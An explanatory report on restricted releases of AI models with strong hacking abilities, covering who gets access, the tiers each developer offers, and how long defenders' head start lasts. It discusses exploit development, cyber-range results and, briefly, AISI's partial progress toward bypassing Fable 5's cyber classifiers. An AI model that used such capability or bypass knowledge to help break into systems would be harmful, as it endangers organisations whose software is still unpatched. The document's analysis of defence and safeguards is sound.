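# Who gets dangerous AI cyber capabilities first when models are released only to selected organisations

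## What is an enterprise-only release, and what ability does it ration?

In an enterprise-only release, a developer gives an AI model, or its least restricted version, only to organisations it has selected, most of them large firms and governments. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, brought the practice to wide notice on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. It said it did not plan to sell the model to the general public, and instead gave it to technology companies, a bank and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the programme, says the company limited access because the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding flaws in software and using them to break in.

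Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that writes, reasons and programs. The ability Anthropic held back is much narrower and is easiest to understand by following a single flaw.

### One flaw, from discovery to fix

Most mistakes in software are harmless. A vulnerability is a mistake that an attacker can use to make the software do something its owner did not allow. FreeBSD, a free operating system for servers, had contained one for 17 years. Its network file-sharing code copied part of each incoming message into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it would fit. A message built to overflow that space could give its sender control of the machine. Until FreeBSD's maintainers learned of the flaw, it was a zero-day, a vulnerability with no fix because the people who could write one don't know about it.

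Early in 2026 a small team at Anthropic used Mythos Preview to look for such flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple procedure. The team placed a program and its source code on an isolated machine and, in a one-paragraph prompt, essentially asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check for suspected flaws, and either reported nothing or wrote up what it had found. With FreeBSD, it worked through hundreds of files in several hours, found the flaw and wrote a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, without human help after the first request.

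People did the work from there. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic reported the flaw to the FreeBSD project. On 24 March Mark Johnston, a FreeBSD developer, wrote the patch, the change that removes the vulnerability. It adds a check that the message fits, according to the note attached to the change, *rpcsec_gss* (Johnston, 2026). A second developer reviewed the patch, and a third, Gordon Tetlow, added it to the code early on 26 March. About three hours later FreeBSD (2026) published an advisory that listed every supported version as affected and credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude".

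A patch protects only those who install it, so the last step falls to whoever runs the machine. Installing it can be easy or tedious. OpenBSD, a related system, fixed a flaw of its own in the same month with three lines of code. heise's *OpenBSD 7.9* notes that people who used the automatic updater were protected by 25 March. Administrators who worked from source code had to apply the change by hand, then build and install a new kernel (the core of the operating system) using the commands in the patch file (OpenBSD, 2026).

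Delay at this stage is dangerous because anyone, including attackers, can see from a published patch where the flaw was. The vulnerability tracker entry *CVE-2026-4747* (vuln.today, 2026) logged public exploit code for the FreeBSD flaw on 1 April, six days after the advisory.

### Why attack and defence need the same skill

Until Carlini sent his report, his work would have looked the same if a criminal had been doing it. Attackers and defenders both read code, guess where it might fail and test the guess. Afterwards, the defender tells the maintainer and the attacker does not. This overlap is why people in the field call the skill dual-use.

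Even the exploit has a defensive purpose. Carlini and colleagues might have dismissed the flaw on a first reading of the FreeBSD code, because a standard protection should have stopped anyone from using it. Only the attempt to build an exploit revealed that the protection did not apply there. The model's ability to break into systems came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised. Anthropic did not train it specifically for this, so there is no separate attacking component to remove.

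Finding a flaw and exploiting it take different levels of skill, and exploitation worried Anthropic more. Its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already good at finding vulnerabilities, but it turned a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times on the same test. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this jump as one of the main reasons for choosing a restricted programme over a general release.

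Experts disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, as they did with fuzzers, tools that feed a program millions of random inputs and watch for crashes. But they concede that attackers could benefit first if developers release models carelessly. Dave Chismon of the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is more pessimistic. He argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

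### Why a small project's flaw becomes a large firm's problem

Anyone may copy open-source code, change it and build it into a product, usually at no charge. A company that needs to play video therefore rarely writes its own decoder. It uses FFmpeg, a free library that nearly every major video service relies on. Linux, another open-source project, runs most of the world's servers. Some open-source projects have paid staff, but many others depend on a few maintainers, who are often unpaid. The firms that ship the code may never have read it closely.

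A flaw in shared code can affect every system that uses it. On the day FreeBSD published its advisory, the makers of MidnightBSD, a smaller operating system with the same file-sharing code, had to issue their own notice, *MNBSD-2026-12* (2026). The two projects' descriptions disagree on the danger. MidnightBSD's notice limits the attack on the kernel to logged-in users, while Johnston wrote that an attacker needed no login.

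To secure its own products, a large firm also has to search other people's code. From the start, Anthropic's programme let recipients scan open-source systems as well as their own.

### What the models could do in April and December 2026

Anthropic published three examples with its April announcement. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. In the third, the model combined several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The maintainers had patched all of these by the time Anthropic published them.

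Carlini and colleagues acknowledge limits that make these examples a little less alarming. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not get into it. The FFmpeg flaw was not critical, and they thought it would be hard to exploit. In Linux, the model found flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but several thousand scans produced no working exploit for any of them. The exploit chains that succeeded worked only for a user who already had access to the machine.

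The low cost of finding flaws is harder to dismiss. A thousand runs over OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and found a 27-year-old flaw, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, although nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning. Outsiders had to take most of the remaining evidence on trust in April, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic could not responsibly describe them.

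The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, independently tested the model on its cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must break into by itself. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to finish a 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours, and it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had deliberately left a way in. AISI declined to say whether the model could break into a well-defended network.

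By December AISI had part of an answer. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on Zero Energy, a much harder range that took five months to build. It imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, the NCSC helped to review its design, and nobody planted a way in. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes separate zones for corporate, management and research systems, protected by measures such as encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated security software on the machines. Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without a login, and was told only to gain administrative control of the research zone.

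| OpenAI model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that failed every time, had come out only in July. As well as trying known techniques, the two models that succeeded formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

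Several things made the task easier than a real break-in. No security team was watching the network, so a model could work for 15 hours without being noticed and removed. AISI had switched off one Windows protection that did not run well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest patches. The most serious defect was a mistake in the router settings, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that the models in effect began as an attacker who already had a foothold. The test is therefore good evidence about what happens once an intruder is inside a network, but weak evidence about whether a model can break in.

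In other respects it may understate the danger, because larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the results. The gain also extended beyond simulated networks to current, off-the-shelf products with no planted flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model solved 63% of the easy tasks on these products, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30% of the medium ones, up from 15%.

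AISI ran all of this with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. Ordinary customers could not buy GPT-6.2 Astra in that state. The kinds of release differ in how much of a model's ability a given customer can use.

### Four kinds of release

The most permissive option is to publish a model's weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers and strip out its refusals, and the developer cannot take it back. On cyber tasks, such open models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months in 2025. AISI later measured a narrower gap, but cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would match the jump made by Mythos Preview. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models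 or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to closed models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that none of the weaknesses these attackers used was new.

With general access under safeguards, anyone can use the model, but it runs on the developer's computers, and the developer blocks certain requests, though imperfectly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

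A third approach is to loosen those limits for verified users, who apply and show that they do legitimate security work. In an enterprise-only release proper, the developer chooses which organisations get access. The boundary between these two approaches has shifted, because since 6 October 2026 Anthropic has been transferring its selected partners into one tier of a programme to which security professionals can apply.

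The difference between an enterprise-only release and a general one may have little to do with the model itself. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and released Claude Mythos 5, at first, only to selected partners. Both use the same underlying model and cost $10 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $50 per million output tokens. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity and a few other sensitive subjects and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions; in the rest, Fable 5 performed much like Mythos 5. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 with the classifiers set to block requests outright, it made no progress on cyberattack tasks, but those tests didn't include attempts to bypass the safeguards. In a brief trial, AISI had made some progress towards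 a general method of bypassing them.

For Mythos 5, then, Anthropic was rationing the removal of a filter. The filter also blocks defenders, because someone who wants an exploit to test an employer's network types much the same request as a thief. In *The safety penalty*, David Bianco (2026) of Cisco complains of a penalty that slows security teams in the middle of an incident. He was writing in August, four months after Cisco became one of Anthropic's launch partners.

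### Who gets the model, who gets the patches, and who gets neither

A company with the unfiltered model can search its own code for flaws and fix them. Many more organisations will never have the model but use software from a company that does. For example, a hospital that uses a major commercial operating system may receive the resulting patches in a routine update, even if nobody there has heard of Mythos. Installing them makes the hospital safer.

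Other organisations have neither the model nor a supplier who has it. Their software may come from their own staff or from a small firm whose code no recipient of the model examines, or it may run on old equipment that nobody updates. How well an enterprise-only release protects the public depends on how many organisations are in this position, and on whether fixes reach everyone else before attackers have a comparable model. Patches can leave some of the unprotected organisations worse off, because attackers can use a patch to find the same flaw in unpatched copies of the code.

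## Who has been let in, in what order and on what terms?

In April 2026, about 50 organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview. By November, an independent security researcher with a passport and a paid Claude subscription could apply to use its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic aimed to answer within two days. OpenAI's scheme for defenders had been open to individuals since February, but in November the company gave its strongest cyber model to only a small group of approved customers.

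The table lists the main steps and who could use each model or scheme when it opened. Several of these groups grew later.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Model or scheme | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI | Trusted Access for Cyber | Individuals who verified their identity; more permissive models by invitation |
| 7 April | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | Eleven named outside organisations and over 40 others |
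| 14 April | OpenAI | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers |
| 7 May | OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Cyber (preview) | Defenders of critical infrastructure |
| 2 June | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations, based in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | Existing partners |
| 10 August | OpenAI | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved individuals and organisations |
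| 2 September | Google | Fairwind Program | Governments and trusted partners |
| 1 October | Google | Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails | Selected defenders |
| 6 October | Anthropic | Three-tier Cyber Verification Program | Approved organisations; individuals in the lowest tier |
| 29 October | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | Vetted defenders |
| 5 November | OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | A small group of approved customers |
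| November | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Members of all three tiers |

### Anthropic chose by the importance of the software

Project Glasswing began with twelve named organisations, including Anthropic itself. The other eleven, all headquartered in the United States, were a bank (JPMorganChase), a non-profit (the Linux Foundation), two security firms (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks) and seven technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom). The announcement did not name the 40 or more other organisations given access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks when the public first heard of it.

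Anthropic promised the partners up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Divided equally among 50 organisations, the credits would come to $2 million each, enough for at least a hundred searches as large as the one that found the old OpenBSD flaw. Prices have since fallen by about two-thirds, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists starting prices of $8 for input and $40 for output.

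The group that joined on 2 June was larger. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says it included industries largely missing from the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Many of the new partners were vendors, companies or non-profits whose code many other organisations rely on. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

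Anthropic came closest to publishing a criterion in that June announcement. It wrote that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not explain the estimate, so outsiders cannot tell which organisations fell just short. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before starting, which is sensible because anyone who broke into a partner's account could also use the model.

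A week later, the existing partners were the first to get Mythos 5. They soon lost it when the US government suspended access under its export controls. Anthropic restored access first to a set of US organisations.

Security workers outside the programme could ask for looser filters, but only on weaker models. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes an early version of the Cyber Verification Program, which was free, had a single level of access and covered the company's Opus and Sonnet models. The scheme still did not offer Mythos-level access in August, when ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* described that as the next phase.

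### OpenAI chose by verified identity

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber two months before Glasswing. Its strongest cyber model at the time, GPT-5.3-Codex, had automatic monitors for suspicious activity that could also interrupt honest work. Under the programme, people who proved their identity could work with fewer interruptions (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group.

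On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI said it was expanding its trusted-access scheme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), only the scheme's highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, the less restricted model released that day, beginning with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

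OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), published two days later, listed 17 organisations that had signed up. Eight were banks or investment firms. Five of the 17 were also launch partners in Glasswing: Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with an example. A user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a program that checks whether a system runs an affected version. For a verified defender, the same model writes the exploit and builds a vulnerable server to try it on. When the user then asks to test the exploit on a live internet address, GPT-5.5 refuses even for the verified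 defender. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber complies, writing a tool for attacking live targets and using it to break into a test server.

In August OpenAI set up two tiers of access under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the surrounding filters, for work such as code review, malware analysis and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds the specialised cyber models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading companies' models.

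Blue did little for people whose work involved attacking systems. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports the company's own test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on. Through Blue, with the filters off, it completed 2.0%, because the model itself still refused nearly all of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was available only in Red, completed 95.0%. Defenders could therefore get help with everyday defence by proving their identity, but those who needed exploits had to get into Red, which at that point accepted individuals as well as organisations.

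### Why the two companies chose differently

Anthropic chose partners based on the code they maintain. In April it described their systems as "a very large portion of the world's shared cyberattack surface". If a few dozen organisations maintain software that runs almost everywhere, giving them the model can protect far more people than they employ. Anthropic also did not think it could safely release the model more widely. A general release would need safeguards that reliably prevented misuse, and in June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them.

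In its April announcement, OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred to apply objective criteria, such as the know-your-customer checks that banks use, and to automate them over time. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, said in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) that "we need to make sure that every single team is empowered". OpenAI also argued that risk depends on who is using a model and how much access they have, as well as on the model itself, so it can allow a user more when it knows more about them.

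Selection by importance is efficient, but it excludes organisations that matter a great deal to a few people. A regional hospital will never meet a test based on 100 million people, however badly an attack would hurt its patients. Identity checks can include the hospital, but they prove only who a user is. A verified user can still misuse the model or lose control of an account, and thousands of users are harder to monitor than 50 organisations. OpenAI therefore combines identity checks with monitoring and account rules. Since 1 September it has required individual Daybreak accounts to use hardware security keys, small physical devices that confirm a login.

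The difference in approach was probably also partly due to the models. OpenAI considered its safeguards good enough for the broad release of its models in April, whereas Anthropic thought its new model was too capable for its existing safeguards. In the autumn the two companies' approaches became more similar. Anthropic started taking applications for Mythos, including from individuals, and OpenAI had a cyber model that it was not ready to give to everyone in its top tier.

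### What Anthropic's three tiers allow

On 6 October Anthropic replaced the single tier of its Cyber Verification Program with three. Every tier includes the Mythos models, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page. The tiers differ in how far Anthropic loosens the filters. The middle tier's name refers to red teams, groups that attack an organisation's systems with permission in order to test them.

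| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Intended users | Security staff, infrastructure operators, maintainers, independent researchers | Testing firms and in-house red teams | Teams that test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers |
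| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but running late | None |

The general models will do much security work for users without tiered access, such as reviewing code, patching known problems and looking for flaws in a user's own source code. Even in the highest tier, Anthropic prohibits the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system so that nobody can use it), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It also warns approved users that the filters may sometimes block work that their tier permits.

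An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number, and confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces the digital keys its software uses to reach the model at least every seven days. From 15 December Anthropic will ban long-lived keys and require a login method that resists phishing.

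Red Team Access requires much more. The organisation must confirm that it carries out background checks, uses only devices it controls and restricts outgoing network traffic. A testing firm also needs a credential in its own name, such as a recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without one can qualify with at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates and evidence of recent client work. This gives small testing firms a published route to access, which Glasswing did not.

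All members must let Anthropic retain data so that it can look for misuse. For Mythos models, the default period is 30 days. Organisations that already have an exemption may keep it, and Anthropic is preparing a system that would store the records on infrastructure the customer controls. Membership covers work on an organisation's own systems, so a security firm needs separate approval to use the model for its clients.

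Specialized Access is the hardest tier to enter, and Anthropic reviews each new applicant in collaboration with the US government. An applicant has to show that it has authority to test critical infrastructure and that Red Team Access prevents it from doing that work. Running such infrastructure is not enough by itself. Anthropic is moving existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access without reapproval for its current models. A company that joined Glasswing in April or June because its code was important therefore gets a higher tier than a newcomer with equally important code, which Anthropic would normally direct to Defense Access.

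Even applicants with genuine papers can be refused. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic may be unable to confirm what an organisation does, or may decide that its main business is not defence. It also considers the applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone will divert the model to another use or compel the applicant to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. These are matters of judgement, so Anthropic still chooses its users, though now from among those who apply. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

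### OpenAI and Google put selected customers first

OpenAI's 5 November announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes the model as finding exploitable flaws and staying within the limits researchers set. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model's cyber ability Critical under the Preparedness Framework, its system for grading dangerous capabilities. GPT-5.6-Cyber, released less than three months earlier, had received the lower rating of High. In OpenAI's tests, the new model turned 948 Linux vulnerabilities into working exploits, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research software.

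Axios had already reported in August that the company was delaying Astra, the general model that GPT-6 Cyber is based on, because Astra had shown critical hacking abilities during safety tests.

OpenAI first released GPT-6 Cyber to a select group of Daybreak Red customers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to extend access to all Red customers over the following weeks. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*, an entry in a software directory, describes the model as open to Red organisations that get additional approval. They must use a single company login with multi-factor authentication. The model costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, two and a half times the starting price of Mythos 5.2. Blue customers did not get GPT-6 Cyber, but OpenAI let more organisations and individual researchers in that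 tier test Astra for defensive work.

On 3 September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to cheaper access, training and technical support for some defenders through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. This is ten times what Anthropic promised in April, but both companies count their own products towards these totals, so neither figure shows how much cash they will spend. OpenAI will spread the subsidised access over six months and has invited local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers to register their interest, according to its *Daybreak* page.

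Google adopted a similar order. In September, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) introduced the Fairwind Program, which gives governments and trusted partners limited access to Google's cyber defence tools. A month later, the company offered selected defenders Gemini 4 Argon without its cyber guardrails. Developers, businesses and consumers would have to wait for the model, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026). As of 29 October, Google had also limited its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to vetted defenders, according to *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026).

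### Is the practice still "enterprise-only" in December 2026?

The term was always a little loose. The Linux Foundation, one of the first outside organisations to get Mythos Preview, is not an enterprise in the usual sense. Being a business has also never been enough to get early access, and Google made ordinary enterprises wait for Argon along with consumers.

In December the most permissive levels of access are still for organisations. Only organisations can join Anthropic's two upper tiers, and TrustList describes GPT-6 Cyber as a model for organisations too. This limits what people who work alone can do. An independent researcher with Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2 to confirm that a flaw exists, but Anthropic places exploit development in Red Team Access, which individuals cannot join.

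The models themselves are no longer limited to selected organisations. A person can apply for Mythos 5.2 from an ordinary paid account, although subscribers to Pro, the cheapest eligible plan, must buy usage credits to run it. OpenAI also takes applications from individuals. But there is still a period at the start of a release when only a few selected organisations have the model. For Mythos-class models with loosened cyber filters, that period lasted six months, from the Glasswing announcement in April to the opening of the three tiers in October. OpenAI spoke of a period of weeks for GPT-6 Cyber.

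In June, when roughly 200 organisations belonged to Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Of Anthropic's three tiers, only Defense Access could approach that number, because it has no default limit on users and accepts people who work alone.

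## How does a head start protect anyone, and how long does it last?

The selected organisations' head start lasts from when they get access to a restricted model until attackers get a comparable one. It protects the public only if the organisations' work reaches ordinary computers before then.

In June Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, which puts a rough limit on that time. It warned that those companies could release the models without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic hoped that defenders might gain "a permanent advantage" if they used the interval well.

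### From a scan to a safer computer

The argument for letting defenders go first is that selected defenders can scan code with the new model and find flaws that attackers would also find if they had it. Maintainers can then write patches, and the people who run the software can install them, before attackers get similar capabilities.

Any of these steps can fail. The model may miss a flaw, or nobody may use it to check the right program. Defenders may spend their time fixing flaws that no attacker would have found, which protects nobody. Some software no longer has anyone to fix it, and Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, call the flaws in such products "immortal". Even when a patch is available, a hospital may delay installing it because it cannot take the machine out of use.

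Because each step depends on the one before, the shares multiply:

share protected = share of dangerous flaws found × share of those patched × share of installations updated

Suppose, purely for illustration, that during the head start defenders find 60% of the dangerous flaws, meaning those that attackers with a comparable model would find and use. Suppose also that maintainers patch half of the flaws found, and 70% of installations receive each patch, all before the head start ends. If each flaw on each machine is counted separately, 21% (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7) are fixed by the time attackers catch up. Another 40% have not been found, 30% have been found but not patched, and 9% have a patch that has not been installed.

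| State of the door when attackers catch up | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Patched, and the patch installed | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 | 21% |
| Patched, but the patch not installed | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 | 9% |
| Found, but not patched | 0.6 × 0.5 | 30% |
| Not found | 0.4 | 40% |

Improving patching alone would help most in this example, because it is the weakest step. If defenders patched every flaw they found, protection would rise from 21% to 42%. If they instead found every dangerous flaw, it would rise only to 35%, because half of the flaws would still lack a patch. If every user updated, it would rise to 30%. Anthropic described a similar real-world bottleneck in June, when it wrote that the hard part was now verifying, disclosing and patching the many flaws its models could find.

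Even 21% may overstate the protection. If a machine's software contains ten dangerous flaws and its owner installs every patch at once, then on the same assumptions defenders have found six and maintainers have patched three. Seven remain, and an intruder may need only one. The 21% is also an average, and protection varies between organisations. A large vendor that has the model, employs people to write patches and updates its customers automatically might manage 80% at every step and fix about half of its flaws, while a small supplier whose code nobody scans fixes none.

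A short head start disrupts the later steps most. Defenders can scan for flaws on the first day, but nobody can install a patch until a maintainer has written it, and a flaw found in the last week will probably still be unpatched when the head start ends.

### Do attackers and defenders find the same flaws?

The first factor depends on rediscovery, the chance that two people searching separately find the same flaw. If that chance is tiny, defenders can fix thousands of flaws and still miss nearly all of the ones attackers will use. Two studies from 2017 produced very different estimates of this chance.

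Ablon and Bogart, at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, obtained rare access to a private group's records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. The public still did not know about over half of the underlying flaws. Outsiders had found and disclosed a median of 0.87% of a stock of such flaws after 90 days, 5.76% after a year, and 40% over the whole 14 years. An exploit and its flaw survived for 6.9 years on average.

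Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, collected more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all rated high or critical, from the bug records of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws had been reported by two independent parties.

| | Found again within about 90 days | Within a year |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's private stock | 0.87% | 5.76% |
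| Chrome | 9.5% | 10.2% |
| Android | 20.2% | 21.9% |

Most of the difference probably comes from who was searching and what they were looking for. The people who report bugs to Google often use the same methods, sometimes the same public tools, and look for the kinds of flaws Google pays for. The group in RAND's data was looking for flaws it could use to break in. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups like this one look for different flaws from public researchers and use different techniques, so the two seldom find the same flaws.

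Both figures are uncertain. Herr and colleagues first published a rate of 15–20%, then found that Google's own testing system had automatically generated many of the Chrome duplicates. Herr and Schneier (2017) explained the mistake in *What You See Is What You Get*, and the lower figures come from the corrected version. Their method also stops counting once a patch is public, since few people report a flaw that everyone knows about. A more basic objection to RAND's figure, raised on the blog hboeck, is that nobody can know how many flaws outsiders have found without seeing what every outsider holds, including those who never disclose anything. Both methods miss attackers who find a flaw and keep quiet, so the true overlap is probably higher than either estimate.

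AI seems to have further raised the rate at which different people find the same bug. Willy Tarreau, who works on the Linux kernel, said in the spring of 2026 that its security list used to get two or three reports a week and now got five to ten a day, most of them correct. He added, in remarks quoted by Willison (2026), that two people now reported the same bug every day, which had never happened before. In May Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux project, complained of "different people finding the same things with the same tools". According to new kernel documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day".

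These are impressions from one very busy project, but a more controlled test supports them. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, took 20 open-source projects as they stood at the start of 2025 and listed 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then had ten AI models search the old code. The best run found only 20.8% of the listed bugs, although about 85% of what the models reported was real. The models mostly found bugs that were not on the list, and they tended to find the same ones as each other. Among bugs of the same type, the findings from separate runs of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times more than with the maintainers' fixes.

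Most of these were ordinary bugs with no security importance, and two runs of one model are bound to resemble each other more than two different models would. Still, an attacker and a defender who rent the same model are much like those two runs. A defender who searches with AI is therefore more likely than the 2017 rates suggest to remove the flaws an AI-equipped attacker would find. But an attacker is also likely to soon find the flaws that defenders find and fail to fix. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the real bugs the models reported would stay unfixed for at least ten years.

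A defender who searches thoroughly with one model can also miss flaws that an attacker could find with another. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small or cheap models on 95 flaws that an AI system had already found in real software, giving each model four tries. The best model found 65 flaws, while all ten together found 85 because they missed different ones.

### Why a patch can endanger people who install it late

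In the worked example, 9% of the doors have a patch that nobody has installed. These doors may be at greater risk than before the search began, because the published patch shows attackers where the flaw is.

Attackers relied on slow patching long before AI. Ablon and Bogart explain that attackers use zero-days against organisations that keep up with their patches, and can attack the rest through flaws that already have a fix. Herr and colleagues note that users and organisations often delay patches for months or longer, so a flaw can stay useful to attackers well after its fix appears.

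Turning a flaw into a working exploit now takes less time. Skilled people took a median of 22 days in RAND's data, but engineers with no security training got an exploit from Mythos Preview overnight. Public exploit code for the FreeBSD flaw appeared six days after the advisory. A test by Simecek and colleagues also suggests that an attacker who works from a patch doesn't need the best model. The cheap models in the test did well partly because the researchers told them which files to look at, usually fewer than a thousand lines. With that help, DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, found 62 of the 95 flaws. A patch narrows the search further, to the exact lines. However, the test covered finding flaws rather than exploiting them, and the researchers work for AISLE, which has its own AI tool for finding vulnerabilities.

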